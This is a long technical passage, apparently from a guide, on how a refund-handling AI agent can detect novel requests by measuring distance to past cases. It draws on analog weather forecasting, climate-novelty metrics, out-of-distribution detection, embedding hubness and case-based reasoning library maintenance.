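Van den Dool's 1989 experiments found another warning sign in the spread of forecasts from different analogs, which the abstract describes as "an eminent predictor of forecast skill." This makes sense because if several past states were about equally close to the present and then diverged, small differences evidently grow fast in that situation, and distance alone cannot show this.

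For the El Niño forecast for the winter of 2014–15, for example, *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* picked the six most similar years since 1950. Three of them led to El Niño and three to neutral conditions, and their January temperatures ranged from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above. A forecaster who looked only at the nearest year would have missed how uncertain the outcome was. In March 2015 NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, finally declared a weak El Niño.

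A wide spread among analog forecasts can come from unresolved noise or from a lack of close analogs. *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles* (Platzer and Chapron, 2025) separates these causes using a version of Lorenz's model, with random noise standing in for small eddies that no weather map shows. One set of 50 forecasts started from the exact present state but with fresh noise. Another started from the 50 nearest analogs but with the noise that actually occurred. Noise caused most of the spread in some regions of the model, while in others the main cause was a shortage of nearby cases in the library. Collecting more cases would help only where cases are scarce, because where noise dominates, even analogs at distance zero diverge.

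There is also a ceiling on how well any spread can predict the error of a single forecast, since widely scattered analogs may still average out close to the truth by luck. If errors follow a bell curve whose width equals the spread, the correlation $\rho$ between the spread and the size of the error satisfies

$$\rho^2=\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\beta^2}}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}e^{-\beta^2}},$$

where $\beta$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the spread. If the spread typically varies by a factor of 1.65 either way, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the correlation is only 0.53, even though the spread is a perfect guide to the *expected* error. Spread that hardly varies from case to case is almost no use as a warning.

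### Analog quality and extreme weather

Scientists who want to know whether climate change altered a particular storm can look for similar weather patterns in an earlier and a later period and compare the conditions that came with them. This works only if similar patterns exist. In *A climate-change attribution retrospective of some impactful weather extremes of 2021*, Faranda, Bourdin and colleagues (2022) therefore computed an analog quality, $Q$, for eight events. $Q$ is the average distance from the event's map of sea-level pressure to the 33 most similar maps in a given period, so a high $Q$ means poor analogs.

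They then computed $Q$ for each of those 33 maps. If the event's $Q$ is in the same range as theirs, its analogs are good. If it is larger, the event is unusual *for weather of its kind*. The refund shop could use this comparison where a single threshold fails. A novel simple request would stand out because its neighbors have much closer matches than it does, while an ordinary complicated request would look normal because its neighbors are equally isolated.

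The comparison is slightly biased toward raising alarms. Because common patterns cluster around the average, the best analog of an unusual map tends to be closer to the average than the map is, and so to have more neighbors.

Medicane Apollo, a hurricane-like storm that flooded parts of Sicily, was the only one of the eight events that Faranda and colleagues called a "black swan" with poor analogs. The first version of *A climate-change attribution retrospective* also applied that label to Filomena, the storm that buried central Spain in snow, but the published version rates Filomena's analogs as moderate. The label can therefore depend on details of the analysis.

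The July 2021 floods in Germany and Belgium killed more than 200 people, far more than Apollo did, but their pressure pattern had good analogs in both periods, so an alarm based on $Q$ would not have flagged them. They were so deadly because extreme rain fell on ground already soaked by three weeks of earlier rain, and a pressure map shows neither the rain nor the wet ground.

ClimaMeter, a project that publishes analyses like these soon after an extreme event, uses $Q$ to score how unique the event is. It finds the 15 best analogs in each half of the record since 1979 and compares the event's $Q$ with that of all days in each half. The score is 5 percent if $Q$ is below the 75th percentile in both halves, 30 percent if it is otherwise below the 95th in both, 60 percent if it is above the 95th in only one, and 95 percent, meaning "the event is unique," if it is above the 95th in both. On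 this basis, ClimaMeter (2023) described a heat wave in September 2023 as "a largely unique event."

These readings are labels, not probabilities. By definition, one day in twenty is above the 95th percentile for its period, so a gauge run every day could label up to 18 days a year as unique. This does little harm as long as ClimaMeter applies the gauge only to weather that has already proved extreme, but an agent's alarm has no such filter.

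### Novel climates and the number of variables

Ecologists have the same problem on a longer time scale when they ask whether a future climate will have any counterpart today. Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach (2007), in *Projected distributions of novel and disappearing climates by 2100 AD*, described each place's climate by four numbers, the temperature and precipitation of June to August and of December to February. To compare a future climate with a present-day one, they divided the difference in each number by its normal year-to-year variation. They called a future climate novel if its distance from the nearest present-day climate anywhere on Earth exceeded 3.22. Under a high-emissions scenario, 12 to 39 percent of the world's land would have a novel climate by 2100.

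A cutoff like 3.22 makes sense only for a fixed number of variables. If every variable is off by one standard deviation, which is nothing special, the distance is 2 with four variables and 10 with a hundred. Mahony and colleagues (2017), in *A closer look at novel climates*, corrected for this with a measure called sigma dissimilarity. They first computed the Mahalanobis distance $D$, so that two variables that always move together don't count twice. Next they asked what share of ordinary years would lie closer to the average than $D$. For $K$ independent bell-curve variables, a standard formula called the chi distribution, $F_K(D)$, gives the share. Last, they expressed that share as the number of standard deviations that would be equally unusual for a single variable:

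$$\sigma=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+F_K(D)}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 68 percent becomes 1σ, 95 percent becomes 2σ and 99.7 percent becomes 3σ. The table shows what this does to a distance of 3.

| Number of variables | Ordinary years that lie farther out than 3 | Sigma dissimilarity of a distance of 3 | Distance needed for 2σ |
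|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 percent | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 percent | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6 percent | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 53 percent | 0.6 | 4.3 |

A distance of 3 is very unusual with one variable but slightly less than typical with ten. The cutoff of 3.22 used by Williams and colleagues is equivalent to about 2.1σ if their four variables are independent. With ten variables, the same cutoff would flag about 41 percent of ordinary years.

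A shop can't simply apply this formula to its embeddings, because they rarely follow a bell curve and $K$ has to be their effective dimension. The chi distribution also describes distances from an average, whereas the precedent distance is the smallest of 10,000 distances and is normally much shorter. The shop can still use the idea behind sigma dissimilarity by computing the precedent distances of ordinary requests that are not in the library and reporting what share of those distances a new request's distance exceeds.

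### Missing variables and an aging library

When Ding and colleagues left out sea surface height and matched on surface temperature alone, the forecasts got substantially worse. Analogs that matched at the surface might still have differed in the heat below it. *Extreme heat wave sampling and prediction with analog Markov chain* (Miloshevich, Lucente and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap in an earlier analog method for heat waves, which ignored soil moisture and so could not reproduce how dry ground worsens them. The paper's own method includes soil moisture, but a neural network still predicted heat waves better once it had hundreds of simulated years to learn from.

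Climate change causes a different problem, because past states occurred under different conditions. The model runs in Ding and colleagues' library all had fixed greenhouse gas levels, some of them from the nineteenth century. Compared with the full systems, their forecasts did worst in the western Pacific and the Indian Ocean, where the observed warming had been strong. They suspected that the missing warming trend was the cause, partly because a library that happened to contain a spurious warming trend did better in the Indian Ocean. Acosta Navarro and colleagues handled this by removing the part of their temperature forecast that came from greenhouse gases and other outside influences, then adding back the amount appropriate to the forecast year.

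### What an agent can borrow

The comparison with neighbors' own distances needs no physics, and neither does Van den Dool's test against persistence. The shop could find the precedent distance beyond which copying the nearest past decision is no more accurate than always making the most common one. Disagreement carries over as well. If the five nearest requests are all close but staff paid three and refused two, the agent has reason to stop even though the precedent distance is small. (It would not catch the diverted refund, since the shop paid all of its neighbors.)

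Other parts of the method depend on how the atmosphere and ocean behave. Similar ocean states stay similar for a while because water moves according to smooth equations, so forecast error shrinks as the analog gets closer. But changing a single field can flip a refund decision from right to wrong, however close the match. Simulated libraries are also much harder to produce for refund requests. Climate models can generate 500 years of believable El Niños because they rest on known physics, whereas a program that invents refund requests will mostly produce the kinds its designers had in mind. Fraudsters also design refund requests to look ordinary, a problem that weather forecasters don't face.

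Acosta Navarro and colleagues could correct old cases for warming because it is gradual and climate models can estimate it. But if the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, every past refund made between day 31 and day 60 immediately becomes a bad precedent. A new request on day 45 would still have many close matches, and they would all wrongly support a refund.

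## Choose the features and the distance measure

A new refund request differs from every past one in many ways, most of which don't matter. The alarm reduces these differences to a single number, so the designer has to decide which details to record and how much weight to give each one.

### The distances and the nearest-neighbor score

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to any number of dimensions:

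$$\lVert x-y\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the two embeddings as well as their directions. Lopez Fune (2026) says in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* that length can reflect things unrelated to meaning, such as how common the words are. The cosine similarity in the refund alarm ignores length. If the designer scales every embedding to length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the past cases in the same order, so the choice between them is a choice of whether to scale.

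Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the features usually vary:

$$D(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature in the library and the covariance of each pair. Suppose the shop measures item price and refund amount in standard deviations from their averages, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. One request is 2 standard deviations above average on both, and another is 2 below on price and 2 above on refund. Both are a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the average request, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second request is farther away because cheap items in the library almost never came with large refunds.

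Detectors for image classifiers often measure Mahalanobis distance from the center of each known class, which assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that their networks' embeddings failed a test of that assumption. They measured the distance to individual training images instead. Their score is

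$$r_k(x)=\lVert x-x_{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training image and all embeddings have length 1. This is the precedent distance under another name. Nearest-neighbor distances were already common in anomaly detection, but Sun and colleagues introduced them as a novelty score for deep networks.

On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, the threshold was set to flag 5 percent of familiar images as novel. The nearest-neighbor score then missed 38 percent of novel images, while a leading Mahalanobis method missed 63 percent with the same network. Without scaling the embeddings to length 1, the nearest-neighbor score missed 61 percentage points more. The network gives familiar images longer embeddings, so before scaling, familiar images can be farther from one another than from novel images.

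Newer methods have outperformed the nearest-neighbor score on some tests. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025), the nearest-neighbor score missed 53 percent of novel images on a benchmark with 100 classes. A new score, based on how far an embedding must move before the classifier's answer changes, missed only 14 percent. On a benchmark with ten classes, however, the nearest-neighbor score missed slightly fewer, 24 percent against 26. The new score also needs a classifier with a fixed list of answers. A refund agent that writes messages and calls software tools doesn't have one.

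### One changed detail among three hundred

Suppose the shop describes each request by $d$ independent features, each scaled to a standard bell curve. For two randomly chosen requests, the difference in any one feature has a variance of 2. Adding up the squares over all the features gives

$$\text{mean of }\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2d,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{8d}.$$

With 3 features, the squared distance averages 6 with a standard deviation of 4.9. With 300 features, it averages 600 with a standard deviation of 49.

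Shifting one feature of the new request by 5, far outside its normal range, adds 25 to the squared distance on average, however many features there are. The table compares this shift with a small shift in every feature. The last column assumes a threshold that 5 percent of ordinary pairs exceed.

| Number of features | Change in the new request | Average addition to squared distance | Addition in standard deviations | Share of changed requests above the threshold |
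|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 in one feature | 25 | 5.1 | about 85 percent |
| 300 | 5 in one feature | 25 | 0.5 | about 13 percent |
| 300 | 1 in every feature | 300 | 6.1 | over 99 percent |

The diverted refund belongs in the second row, since only the payout account has changed. The shop's first request in Welsh is more like the third, because a new language shifts much of the embedding a little. An alarm with 300 equally weighted features would therefore stop the harmless request and usually let the fraud through. (Code has the same problem, since a vulnerable function and its patched version may differ by one line.)

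These figures are for the distance to a *randomly chosen* past case. The nearest of 10,000 cases is closer, and its distance varies less from one request to the next, so the same change stands out more. With 300 features, the change is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is still well inside the ordinary range.

A low effective dimension makes close matches easier to find, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the 300 features are really three quantities recorded 100 times each, the squared distance still averages 600, but its standard deviation is 490. A shift of 5 in a separate payout field would then raise the squared distance by only 0.05 standard deviations, because Euclidean distance counts each of the three quantities 100 times.

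### Small edits in text

Text embeddings can also miss small changes. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company, each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20 percent and 5 percent. The correct answer was closer to the question 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. With four-digit numbers, the models did no better than chance. This task is harder than what an alarm needs, since an embedding could change when an amount changes without showing which amount satisfies the question. Still, these results give little reason to trust an embedding with refund amounts.

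Negation looks even worse at first. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the opposite claim scored as closer to the original than a harmless rewording did.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) also found that a reversed decision was closer to the original than a faithful restatement was, in all 180 comparisons. Much of this came from word overlap. People usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, but they restate it in different words. The reversals shared about 72 percent of their words with the original, and the restatements only 6 percent. When the researchers matched the two for overlap, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. So embeddings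 do register negation, but this doesn't help the shop much, because its customers' messages aren't matched for word overlap.

*ALEE* (2026) tested embeddings across many languages and found that negation was consistently the easiest of four kinds of change to detect. The other three were swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its opposite, and replacing a word with a more general term. Developers can train an embedding to respond more strongly to such edits, but *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) found that this makes it generalize less well as a search tool.

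### How much the features can reveal

No distance can recover information that the features don't contain. Li and colleagues estimated this limit for four image networks trained on ImageNet, using three collections of novel images that showed new kinds of object, textures and wildlife. For each network and collection, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on labeled embeddings of both familiar and novel images, then tested it on images it hadn't seen. A real alarm never gets labeled examples of the novelty it has to detect, so the oracle's score is roughly the best that any distance on the same features could achieve.

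On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate novel from familiar cases. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find a curved boundary that a linear one misses. An alarm, though, has much less information than either classifier. The clearest example of poor separation is the unseen dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network was 95 percent accurate on its own three classes, but its embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats.

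Features that reveal the novelty may still get lost among those that don't. Li and colleagues reduced each embedding to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation and kept the number that gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the two transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The explanation is the same as in the table above, where a change that is obvious among 3 features almost disappears among 300.

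Unfortunately, finding those directions required the novel images. The 32 directions that worked best for new kinds of object made detection worse for textures and wildlife. This is to be expected, since a texture differs from an ordinary photo in its surface pattern, while a new object may differ mainly in shape. Similarly, for refund requests, the item type and event date would reveal the first concert ticket, but only the payout account would reveal the diverted refund.

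Training on examples of novelty helps a network detect only novel things that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else." It then did well at recognizing bottles and cans as novel, but was unreliable with hamsters and mice because they are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Whether a broader embedding solves it

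The best reply to Li and colleagues is that most of their networks were trained on a narrow task, whereas the shop would use a general-purpose embedding. That model's training data would cover much of the internet, including dogs, concert tickets and Welsh.

Their scaling results partly support this. They compared 12 models of increasing size and breadth of training, and the larger ones learned more of the features that separate novel from familiar images, but progress was slow. The largest was a version of DINOv2, a 2023 model trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. With its features, the oracle still had an error of more than 5 percent on new kinds of object. The best detection method fell well short of the oracle at every model size, and much of that gap disappeared when Li and colleagues selected the relevant features for the method.

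The reply therefore works fairly well against missing features, since newer embeddings probably miss less than DINOv2 did. It works poorly against irrelevant features, because a broader embedding also records more about each request, and most of that will be irrelevant to any one kind of novelty. The designer still has to work out which features to keep, however large the model is.

Tests can also overstate how well a broadly trained model detects novel cases. Li and colleagues compared 54 models, using the classifier's confidence instead of a distance, and found that detection improved sharply for models whose earlier training had included the collection the "novel" images came from. The shop can't count on its model having already seen examples of a new kind of fraud.

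### Hubs

In high dimensions, a few past cases are among the nearest neighbors of many others, even ones they have little in common with. Researchers call these cases hubs. An antihub is a case that is not among the nearest neighbors of any other.

Hubs follow from the same arithmetic as before. Seen from the average request, two random requests in many dimensions lie almost at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, with distances measured from the average,

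$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2\approx\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2.$$

A past case slightly nearer the average than the rest is therefore slightly nearer to everything. When all distances are almost equal, this small difference is enough to repeatedly make it the nearest neighbor. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain in *GICDM* that deleting these hubs only turns the next most central cases into hubs. Collecting more data doesn't remove the effect.

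Salvy and colleagues measured hubs in 17 pairings of an embedding with an image or music collection. They listed each item's five nearest neighbors. The most popular 1 percent of items appeared on these lists 4 to 17 times as often as the average item, and between 9 and 31 percent of items appeared on none. Without hubs, the most popular 1 percent would appear a little over twice as often as average, and fewer than 1 percent of items would appear on no list.

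Hubs also occur in text. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a search of 100,000 text passages with 6,980 queries, each returning ten passages. With one common method of condensing a passage into a single embedding, the search never returned 97 percent of the passages. Any method would have missed at least 30 percent, because the queries returned only 69,800 results in total. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, compared short pieces of text using the internal representations of five language models and found hubs that were neighbors of texts with quite different meanings.

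If the agent copies the decision from its nearest precedent, that decision may be irrelevant when the precedent is a hub. The alarm has a different problem, because a novel request near the average gets a *small* precedent distance. With 300 bell-curve features, ordinary requests are typically about 24.5 apart, but a request exactly at the average is only about 17 from a typical past case. Ordinary requests are all far from the average because each has its own mixture of high and low values, so a request at the average would be unlike anything in the library and yet look more familiar than an ordinary one. A vague message that names no item, price or reason might be a real example. Salvy and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial points on spheres of different sizes. In high dimensions, the points in one set were closer to the other set than that set's own points were to each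 other, though the two sets never overlapped.

Scaling every embedding to length 1 helps only partly. It reduced the average popularity of the top 1 percent from 8.8 times the norm to 6.0. A better correction divides each distance by how isolated the two points are:

$$d'(x,p)=\frac{\lVert x-p\rVert}{\sqrt{\mu_x\,\mu_p}},$$

where $\mu$ is a point's average distance to its own nearest neighbors. Applied repeatedly, this brought the figure down to 1.7 and left almost no antihubs.

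An alarm should not use the formula unchanged. A novel request is isolated, so its $\mu_x$ is large, and dividing by it would cancel out the isolation the alarm is meant to detect. A simple alternative is to divide by $\mu_p$ alone. A new request 0.10 from a shoe return whose own neighbors are at 0.05 would then score 2, while one 0.33 from a furniture return whose neighbors are at 0.30 would score only 1.1. Hubs usually have close neighbors, so dividing by $\mu_p$ also makes them count as farther away. Climate scientists make much the same comparison when they judge an event's analogs against the analogs of similar weather.

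### Detection needs an assumed gap

An alarm trained only on familiar examples can't learn to detect novelty without some assumption about where novelty lies, even with ideal features and unlimited data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

Even if novel and familiar inputs never coincide, any finite library of past cases is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between them, some of which run arbitrarily close to the past cases. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every such situation. When 5 percent of requests are novel, this limit is 4.75 percent, only slightly below the 5 percent error rate of an alarm that never sounds.

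Detection becomes learnable if the designer knows that every novel input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The designer can then draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each past case and flag any input outside the balls. This is a precedent-based alarm with its threshold at $\tau$. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the library grows. The library size needed depends on the situation, and no single size is enough for every situation unless the familiar inputs also lie within a known range. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a smoothness assumption can replace the minimum distance. If the density of familiar or novel inputs can't change too abruptly, few novel inputs can lie very close to familiar ones.

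The shop chooses features largely to create this gap. The diverted refund has practically no gap from the honest ones in a general text embedding, but it does have one in a record that compares the payout account with the paying account.

### Practical choices

The shop should store amounts, dates and accounts as separate fields alongside the text embedding. Relations between fields are often more useful than raw values. For example, the refund divided by the price reveals an overpayment at any price, and the number of days past the return deadline stays meaningful when the deadline changes.

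The designer can check what the text embedding misses with a test from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026). It starts from a list of harmless edits to a text and a list of edits that change its meaning. The measure is

$$\Delta^2=\min_{\text{meaning-changing}}\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert^2-\max_{\text{harmless}}\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $E(x)$ is the embedding of the original text and $E(x')$ that of the edited one. In the sentence about grants, the negation moved the embedding by 0.04 and the rewording by 0.08 (twice their cosine distances, for embeddings of length 1), so $\Delta^2$ is −0.04. When the result is negative, no threshold on distance from the original can accept every harmless edit and stop every dangerous one.

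**Separate distances for risky fields.** If everything goes into one distance, a text embedding with 1,000 numbers will outweigh five structured fields. It's better to compute a separate distance for each group of fields that could cause harm, and raise an alert if any distance is too large. Suppose the shop groups four independent fields about where the money goes. A shift of 5 in one of them adds 4.4 standard deviations to the group's squared distance, compared with 0.5 when the field is one of 300 features.

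More groups also mean more false alarms. Ten groups that each flag 1 percent of ordinary requests could together flag up to 10 percent. If a group contains only one yes-or-no field, a written rule does the same job more clearly. A group distance is most useful for combinations that no written rule covers, such as an unusually large refund to a payout account added that morning, but somebody still has to realize that those fields matter.

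Whitening rescales and rotates the features so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Euclidean distance on the whitened features equals Mahalanobis distance on the originals. Whitening stops 100 copies of one quantity from counting 100 times, and it gives more weight to fields that rarely change. If the payout account differed from the paying account in only one past request in 1,000, a mismatch would add about 1,000 to the squared distance. An equally rare but harmless difference, such as a customer's choice of gift wrap, would add just as much.

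The evidence on whitening whole embeddings is discouraging. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of ImageNet features with a plain, unwhitened one, detection of new kinds of object steadily improved. An embedding with 1,536 numbers also has more than a million variances and covariances, which is a lot to estimate from 10,000 requests. A sensible starting point is to whiten the structured fields and scale the text embedding to length 1 without whitening it.

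A large $k$ reduces the effect of mislabeled records but makes rare, legitimate requests look novel. If the library holds four piano returns and $k$ is 10, the fifth piano return will still look far from precedent.

The best $k$ grows with the library. Sun and colleagues got their best results on ImageNet with $k=1{,}000$ for the full collection of more than a million images and $k=10$ for a random 1 percent of it, and the two settings detected novelty about equally well. On two smaller collections of 50,000 images each, they chose 50 and 200. These choices amount to about one to four neighbors per thousand cases, or 10 to 40 for the shop. The piano returns are a reason to start at the low end of that range, or below it if many legitimate kinds of request have fewer than ten past cases. Using the average of the first $k$ distances instead of the $k$-th distance made little difference in Sun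 and colleagues' tests.

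## Build and maintain the library of past cases

A precedent distance depends as much on the cases the shop has stored as on the new request. The wrong cases can make a dangerous request look familiar or an ordinary one look strange.

### Two assumptions that can fail separately

Case-based reasoning relies on two assumptions, which Leake and Wilson (1999) named and defined. Problem-solution regularity means that similar problems have similar solutions. Problem-distribution regularity means that new problems resemble those already in the library.

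The first request to refund a concert ticket breaks only the assumption about distribution, because it resembles nothing on file. Similar ticket requests may well deserve similar decisions, so a few correct ones would soon be useful precedents. Cutting the return period from 60 days to 30 breaks only the assumption that similar requests deserve similar decisions. Old refunds from day 45 still match new requests but no longer show the right decision. Wilson (2001), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, gives the example of a route planner that ignores direction of travel when it looks up old routes. It can work well for years and then fail in a district full of one-way streets.

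A distance alarm can detect new kinds of request, but it can't detect that similar requests now need different decisions. Wilson's measures of the two regularities make this clear. Problem-distribution regularity is the share of requests whose nearest past case is closer than some limit $\tau$:

$$\frac{\text{requests with precedent distance below }\tau}{\text{all requests}}.$$

If $\tau$ is the alarm's threshold, regularity is the share of requests that don't set off the alarm. When the alarm sounds for 135 of 1,000 requests, regularity is 86.5 percent, and the shop can calculate this without extra work.

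Wilson measures problem-solution regularity by taking the past cases that the distance ranks closest to each request, finding what share of them are also among the most useful in the library, and averaging this over all requests. This requires knowing which cases would have been most useful, which the software doesn't know when it retrieves them. A system called ROBBIE handled this by solving each problem first, then searching the library again for the case with the most similar solution. If this was a different case, the original one was probably the wrong one to retrieve. This method wouldn't help the shop much, because a $60 refund for shoes has the same solution as a $60 refund for a kettle.

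Wilson also recommends watching both figures over time. If few requests have close matches but the share is rising, ordinary use is filling the library and the shop can wait. If the share is flat or falling, the shop has to find more cases. A drop in problem-solution regularity suggests that the rules or the mix of requests has changed. The shop will notice this drop only if it checks decisions, because the distances may not change.

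### What six refund cases can cover

The number of cases in a library is a poor measure of its competence, meaning the range of problems it can solve. *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model* (Smyth and McKenna, 2000) estimates competence from two kinds of sets. The coverage set of a case contains the problems that the case can solve, and the reachability set of a problem contains the cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so the model uses the stored cases as a sample of them. The following example applies the model to a library of six refunds.

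| Past case | Cases it can solve | Cases that can solve it | Relative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shoes too small, returned on day 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 |
| 2. Shoes too small, day 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 |
| 3. Shoes too small, day 11 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 |
| 4. One of two pairs returned, bought with a voucher | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 5. Kettle that broke after three weeks | 5 | 5 | 1 |
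| 6. Piano, refunded minus the cost of collection | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Case 4 solves the plain shoe returns because staff can follow it and skip the voucher arithmetic. The plain returns can't solve case 4, since none of them shows how to split a voucher between two pairs. The last column shares out the credit for each problem among the cases that can solve it:

$$\text{relative coverage}(c)=\sum_{c'\in\text{coverage}(c)}\frac{1}{\text{number of cases that can solve }c'}.$$

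For case 1 this is ¼ + ¼ + ¼, and for case 4 it is the same plus 1.

Next, the model finds a small set of cases, called the footprint, that covers everything the full library covers. It repeatedly picks the case with the largest coverage and crosses off everything that case can solve. Here it picks case 4, then cases 5 and 6. Their relative coverage adds up to 3.75, which is the library's competence score.

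Suppose the shop adds 1,000 more plain shoe returns. The library grows from 6 cases to 1,006, but its score rises only from 3.75 to just under 4. Adding a single concert ticket refund instead would have raised it by 1. Near-duplicates also make the average precedent distance misleadingly low. If most new requests are for shoes, nearly all will have an excellent match, and the average will hide how far the piano is from any past case. The shop should report precedent distances separately for each kind of request.

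The score has two weaknesses. It rests on the assumption that the library is a fair sample of future requests, so a kind of request that is missing from the library doesn't lower it. It also depends on what "solve" means. In their experiments on travel and property records, Smyth and McKenna counted a problem as solved if its similarity to the retrieved case passed a threshold. Coverage defined this way only measures similarity, so to learn anything new from the score, the shop has to judge whether following the past decision would have been right.

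Researchers developed competence models to help decide which cases to delete. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) started a property valuation system with 50 cases that could solve all 160 test problems. They let it learn new cases up to a limit of 75, after which it had to delete a case for each one it added. The share of problems it could solve fell to 86 percent when it deleted cases at random, and to 80 percent when it deleted the cases that had saved the least work. The share stayed at 100 percent when the system deleted redundant cases first and kept the pivotal ones, meaning cases that no other case can solve. In the refund library, cases 4, 5 and 6 are pivotal. A policy based on frequency of use would delete a case like the piano return.

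The alarm needs the redundant cases, though. If the shop deleted cases 1 to 3, staff could still settle a plain shoe return by adapting case 4, but that return would lie farther from its nearest case and might set off the alarm. A shop that prunes its library to speed up retrieval should therefore keep a fuller copy for measuring distances.

### The nearest case and the most useful one

*Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* (Smyth and Keane, 1994) tested whether the most similar case is also the easiest to adapt. It used Déjà Vu, a system that wrote control software for vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. With a library of 45 cases from one mill layout, the most similar case was the easiest to adapt for 70 percent of new problems. With 120 cases from eight layouts, that share fell to 12 percent. In the larger library, the similarity measure favored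 cases from the same layout as the new problem because the vehicle and loading bay names matched exactly, but cases from other layouts often needed fewer changes.

Their alternative checked during retrieval which differences the system had rules for adapting, then chose the case that needed the least work. It found the easiest case every time in both libraries. This is partly expected, because the method uses the adaptation knowledge that largely determines which case is easiest. The 12 percent figure doesn't depend on this, and it matters more for an alarm.

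The same could happen at the shop with a request to return one of two kettles bought with a voucher. The nearest past case might be the return of a broken kettle, but the return of a pair of shoes bought with a voucher is more useful because it shows how to calculate the refund. So the library may lack a helpful case when the precedent distance is small, or contain one when it is large. Language models probably weaken the link between distance and usefulness further, since they can make many adaptations for which Déjà Vu would have needed a specific rule.

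### Confidence from the neighbors' outcomes

Combining distance with the outcomes of past cases predicts failure better than distance alone. *Generating Estimates of Classification Confidence for a Case-Based Spam Filter* (Delany, Cunningham and colleagues, 2005) describes a filter that compares each new email with stored ones and labels it spam only if all its nearest neighbors are spam. The researchers wanted to mark some spam verdicts as confident, so that users could skip those emails when checking the spam folder for legitimate mail. They scored each confidence measure by the share of spam verdicts it could mark as confident without including any legitimate email. The table gives the results for five collections of email from two people.

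| Confidence measure | Worst collection | Best collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far down the list of neighbors the first legitimate emails appear | 23% | 76% | 52% |
| Similarity to the nearest spam, divided by similarity to the nearest legitimate email | 16% | 84% | 49% |
| A similar ratio, using only the *k* nearest emails | 21% | 91% | 55% |
| Total similarity of the spam among the *k* nearest | 21% | 91% | 53% |
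| Average similarity of the spam among the *k* nearest | 20% | 91% | 50% |
| All five combined | 55% | 94% | 79% |

The average similarity in the fifth row is the measure here closest to a precedent distance. It did very well on one collection and badly on two others, and no other single measure was reliable either. Combining the measures helped a great deal. Delany and colleagues set the thresholds on the same emails they used for scoring, so these figures are optimistic, but they report that a simple vote among the measures also worked very well on unseen mail. The scores of other classifiers were no more dependable than the single measures. Naive Bayes, a common spam filter at the time, could not mark any verdict as confident in two of the five collections.

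Cheetham and Price had earlier described 12 such measures and combined them with a decision tree learned from past results. Delany and colleagues reported that this method still could not reliably prevent confident but wrong predictions. Cheetham and Price stressed that it needs updating as the problems change.

The shop could also use the agent's past accuracy on similar requests. If staff later reversed three of the ten nearest decisions, the agent has reason to stop, even if those cases closely match the new request. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, because three reversals are compatible with a true error rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Using more cases would make the estimate steadier, but some of them would be less relevant.

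None of these measures replaces distance for detecting novelty. The five nearest neighbors of the first concert ticket request might all be ordinary refunds that the shop was right to pay, so they would agree perfectly even though none involved concerts. Both approaches still miss the diverted refund.

### When an agent records its own experience

In the systems above, the library usually held correct answers. Wilson's definitions assume that the system adds the correct solution to the library after every problem, using outside feedback if necessary. Many language-model agents instead store whatever they did, whether or not it was correct.

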